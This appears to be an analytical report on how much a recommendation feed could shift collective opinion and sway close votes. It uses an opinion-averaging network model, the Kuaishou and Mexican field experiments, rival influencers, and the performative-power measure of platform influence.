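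Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that trials on individuals will usually understate collective effects. For example, a participant who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. They apply this criticism to the X trial too. They also point out that feedback can dampen or even reverse an effect, so a multiplier below 1 is possible.

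#### Evidence on the multiplier

The clearest comparison comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two simultaneous versions of an experiment there, which tested changes meant to make users share more videos. One version assigned users individually, while the other sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact with one another and assigned whole clusters.

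| Measure | Increase when users were assigned individually | Increase when clusters were assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Users who shared anything | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Users who sent a message | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The increase in shares was 3.4 times as large when treatment was assigned by cluster as when it was assigned individually. In the individual version, half of the shares that treated users sent to other participants went to people in the treatment group, compared with 90% in the cluster version. An averaging model with θ = 0.2 and β = 0.02 gives a similar result. If half of each person's friends are in their own group, the two groups end up 0.02 apart. If 90% are, the difference is 0.053, which is 2.7 times as large but still well short of the full effect of 0.09.

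The Kuaishou figures concern sharing, which spreads more directly than opinion does. A shared video arrives in a friend's messages and invites one in return, but people who change their minds may never mention it. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) cites other experiments in which the error from users influencing one another was about as large as the effect itself. If those experiments underestimated the effect, the multiplier would be around 2.

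*Mass Political Information on Social Media* (Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) reports a more directly political experiment, run in Mexico with a non-partisan group that bought Facebook ads in the week before the 2018 municipal elections. The ads told people how much irregular spending auditors had found in their municipality. In each of 128 municipalities, the researchers randomly chose whether the ads would target none, 20% or 80% of the electorate, and which neighbourhoods would receive them.

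Where auditors had found little or no irregular spending, the mayor's party gained 2 to 3 percentage points of the vote in targeted neighbourhoods if the ads covered 20% of the municipality, and 7 to 8 points if they covered 80%. People in targeted neighbourhoods saw and watched the ads about equally often at both coverage levels, so the difference came from how many other people in the municipality were targeted. In neighbourhoods that the ads skipped, the party gained almost as much as in targeted ones when coverage was 80%, but almost nothing when it was 20%.

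The averaging model, with the same θ and β as before and a well-mixed municipality, predicts much of this pattern:

| Share of people targeted | Shift among targeted people | Shift among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.077 | 0.057 |

The model predicts too much spillover at 20% coverage, though. Perhaps voters coordinate only when they believe many others have heard the same news, which would make the effect grow faster than coverage. The mismatch could also be due to chance.

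Only about 15% of targeted adults watched even three seconds of an ad. If they alone had produced the 7-point gain, nearly half of them would have had to switch their vote, so conversation probably produced most of it. The gains were also larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends, and Enríquez and colleagues found no sign that politicians or the press had reacted to the ads. This is the best evidence that treating many people together has a disproportionate effect on politics. But credible news about a mayor's honesty shortly before a vote gives people more to talk about than a slight tilt in a feed does.

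None of these experiments measured the multiplier for opinions that a feed has shifted. A value of 2 is reasonable for an illustration, but an analyst should also try 1 and 5. The multiplier can't be applied to every row of the first table, because averaging never moves people past the feed's position. For example, multiplying 0.61 by 4.5 would put the population almost two standard deviations beyond the posts it was reading.

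### Rivals, other news and users who leave

News that participants read outside the feed already limited the feed's effect during the X trial, so subtracting the influence of that news from the 0.12 would count it twice. Outside news does limit the multiplier, however. An outlet that doesn't change its stance limits how far people's opinions move, much as their starting opinions do, so its weight should be included in θ.

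A user's friends can also limit a feed's influence. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves that in its model, recommended posts have less influence on a user when friends have more. This is consistent with the case of the user whose opinion moved by only 0.02 because their friends' opinions did not change. Friends offer much less protection once they are reading the same feed.

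Rivals who respond to the feed need an adjustment of their own. Suppose everyone also gives a weight $r$ to a rival whose posts are as far from the starting opinions as the feed's, but on the other side. If $r$ comes out of the weight on friends, the average moves by

$$\frac{\beta-r}{\theta+\beta+r}$$

of the gap. Two equally strong rivals cancel out, and a weak one still reduces the shift by more than its weight might suggest, because it adds to the denominator as well.

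Gabriel Gentil and Amit Bhaya study rival influencers in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*. In each round, every influencer weighs how far people's opinions are from the influencer's own target against the effort of pushing them closer. The paper proves that, however much the targets conflict, there is exactly one set of pushes in which no influencer has a reason to change their own.

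This competition can leave both campaigns worse off than if neither had acted. For example, one campaign may want to move a single resident's opinion from 0.50 to 1, while another wants to move it to 0. Each campaign's loss is the squared distance between the resident's opinion and its target, plus the square of its push. If neither acts, each loses 0.25. If only the first acts, it pushes by 0.25 and reduces its loss to 0.125. If both act, they push by 0.5 in opposite directions, the resident stays at 0.50, and each loses 0.5. The average opinion can therefore stay the same even when two campaigns are pushing hard to change it.

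The average opinion can hide growing division. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026) models users who pretend to hold a different starting opinion to sway others, sometimes towards conflicting goals. On network data from Twitter, Reddit and political blogs, these users could greatly increase polarization and disagreement, although adding more of them sometimes reduced disagreement because they offset one another. Competition between manipulators therefore gives the average opinion some protection but does not prevent division.

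Choosing targets may not help a rival much. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network* (2017) studies two camps with limited budgets in the Friedkin-Johnsen model and finds that, for one common way of assigning weights, spreading the budget at random is as good as any other plan.

Users who leave the app still hear from friends who use it. With θ = 0.38 and β = 0.12, everyone moves by 0.24 if everyone stays. If a quarter of users leave and shift the weight they gave the feed to other people, the average shift falls to 0.19. Those who left still move by 0.12, half as far as if they had stayed. Users can also stay and avoid the posts, but *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* leaves to future work what happens when the platform adjusts its recommendations in response.

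The next table applies these corrections one after another to the case where the 0.12 has already levelled off. It assumes a well-mixed population, a feed weight of 0.12 and no weight on people's own current opinions, so a single treated user moves by 0.12 however stubborn they are.

| Step | θ = 0.08 | θ = 0.38 | θ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user gets the feed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Everyone gets it | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
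| A quarter of users leave | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| A rival with a weight of 0.03 pushes back | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, the corrections happen to cancel with the numbers chosen, so the estimate is back at 0.12. It is more useful to compare the estimates across the bottom row, which come from the same trial result but differ by a factor of four because nobody knows how stubborn people are.

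### What a small shift does to a close vote

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would hardly show in a graph of public opinion, but it could change the result of a vote if many people are close to the point between opposing and supporting a proposal. Suppose opinions on the congestion charge follow a bell curve and 48% of voters support it. If everyone moves 0.12 standard deviations toward support, 52.8% are in favor and the charge passes. In a city with 100,000 voters, about 4,800 people would have changed sides.

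The X trial found changes of about this size on single questions. People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Their party loyalty didn't change, so this example fits a referendum on a new issue better than a contest between two familiar parties.

The charge passes only if it was already close to passing. For each estimate in the bottom row of the table, this is the support it would have needed without the feed:

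| Shift in standard deviations | Support needed without the feed |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 47% |
| 0.12 | 45% |
| 0.30 | 38% |

The effect also depends on how many voters use the app. According to a survey that Gauthier and colleagues cite, half of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, counting all platforms together. If half of the city's voters use the app and only they change their views, support rises from 48% to 50.4%, which is still just enough for the charge to pass. If a tenth of voters use it, support rises by half a point and the charge fails.

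A feed that can identify undecided people could change the result just as much while moving the average much less. The only people who change sides in this example are the 4.8% who started less than 0.12 standard deviations below the halfway line. If the feed moves only them, and we ignore what they tell their friends, the average rises by less than 0.006 standard deviations, which is too little for any realistic survey of average opinion to detect.

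The estimate also depends on how opinions are distributed. If the city is divided into two camps and only a third as many people are near the halfway line, a shift of 0.12 changes about 1.6% of votes instead of 4.8%.

### Measuring and reporting a platform's power

Regulators and researchers could compare platforms more easily if everyone reported the same kind of number. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose one. *Performative power* is the largest average change in people that a platform could cause by choosing a different action from some specified set:

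$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\big]$$

Here $U$ is the set of users, $z(u)$ is what user $u$ does or thinks now, and $z_f(u)$ is what that user would do or think if the platform took action $f$. The symbol sup means the largest value over all the actions considered.

A figure for performative power means little without a list of the platform actions considered. Suppose the feed that Ana and Ben see, whose share is 25% for both, currently has a stance of 0.5. If the platform may show any stance from 0 to 1, it can shift both their opinions by at most 0.125, so its performative power is 0.125. If the law allowed it to change the stance by at most 0.1, its power would be 0.025.

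The definition counts individual changes whatever their direction. If the feed shows Ana only support and Ben only opposition, she moves up by 0.05 and he moves down by 0.05. The definition counts this as a change of 0.05, although their average hasn't moved. Someone concerned with collective opinion should also report the change in the average or the majority.

The main advantage is that nobody needs to know the platform's algorithm or aims. Any measured effect of a single action is a lower bound on $P$, since the platform might have had a stronger option. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this approach to study search engines without the companies' help. A browser extension rearranged results at random for more than 80 people over five months and about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down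 two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

These effects on clicks are large, but someone who clicks a different article about the congestion charge may finish it with the same opinion as before. In terms of the model, the search experiment measures how much a platform can change what people see, and the X trial is one of the few studies that also measure what people think afterward.

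The effect on single users isn't necessarily a lower bound on the effect on a population. Hardt and colleagues prove that the effect of a higher position is a lower bound on performative power if what one user sees doesn't affect what another user does, but in a social network it does. In the averaging model, the figure from isolated users (0.02) is still a lower bound, because friends who see the same posts push each other in the same direction, which raises the effect to 0.09. If feedback dampens the effect, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues think possible, the figure from isolated users may not be a lower bound.

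In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a platform has the most power when it is a monopoly and can treat each user differently, so both conditions should raise the estimate. The estimate should be lower where users have alternatives outside the market, which reduce the platform's power, or where two firms offer interchangeable services, since that competition can remove it entirely. Social apps are rarely interchangeable because users who switch leave friends behind, so competition would probably protect people less than the model implies.

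*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this research, notes that the measure can be used to assess what a platform could do or what it has already done. For a feed, a useful report would give the population, the question people answered, the change in ranking, the length of the test and whether friends received the same feed. Such a report would not settle whether the platform had done anything wrong. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a potential for harm, and say that showing actual harm takes further argument.

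### Which features of a network matter

The table brings together the features that affect how much control a feed could gain. "Every opinion", "average" and "majority" are the three aims of control.

| Feature | Effect on control | Aim it concerns | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stubbornness | Lowers the limit on the shift, which people also reach sooner | All three | Good in small discussion groups; no measurements on a live feed |
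| Higher feed weight | Raises the limit | All three | Clear in models; field trials measure it only indirectly |
| Wider reach | Raises the shift, including among people the feed doesn't reach | Average, majority | Good: field experiments in Mexico and on Kuaishou, though not on feeds and opinions together |
| Stubborn people in central positions | Lowers the feed's share but gives those people more influence | Average | Models only |
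| Higher density | Usually lowers the number of drivers; leaves the feed share unchanged if everyone has the same θ and β | Every opinion, average | Strong for drivers; Mexican results suggest larger effects in well-connected places |
| More uneven degree | Raises the number of drivers; often makes hubs more valuable to a campaigner with limited access | Every opinion, average | Strong for drivers; mostly models for the average |
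| More clustering | Little effect on the number of drivers; can slow the spread of a message | Every opinion, majority | Simulations, with mixed results |
| Nearness to a threshold | Makes a small extra push matter much more | Majority | Good for naming conventions; weak for political beliefs |

The row on density needs a qualification. In simulations by Min and colleagues, the understatement from testing users one at a time was five times as large when people averaged 20 links as when they averaged four. But in an averaging model, having more friends makes no difference by itself, because each friend gets a smaller weight. Density would raise the multiplier only if people with more friends also gave more total weight to what friends say. This seems plausible for sharing videos and less so for opinions about a tax.

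For a feed that already reaches most of a population, the first three rows and the last are worth most of an analyst's time. Unfortunately, measuring stubbornness and feed weight takes long experiments on groups of friends, while anyone with a list of who follows whom can calculate degree and clustering in an afternoon.
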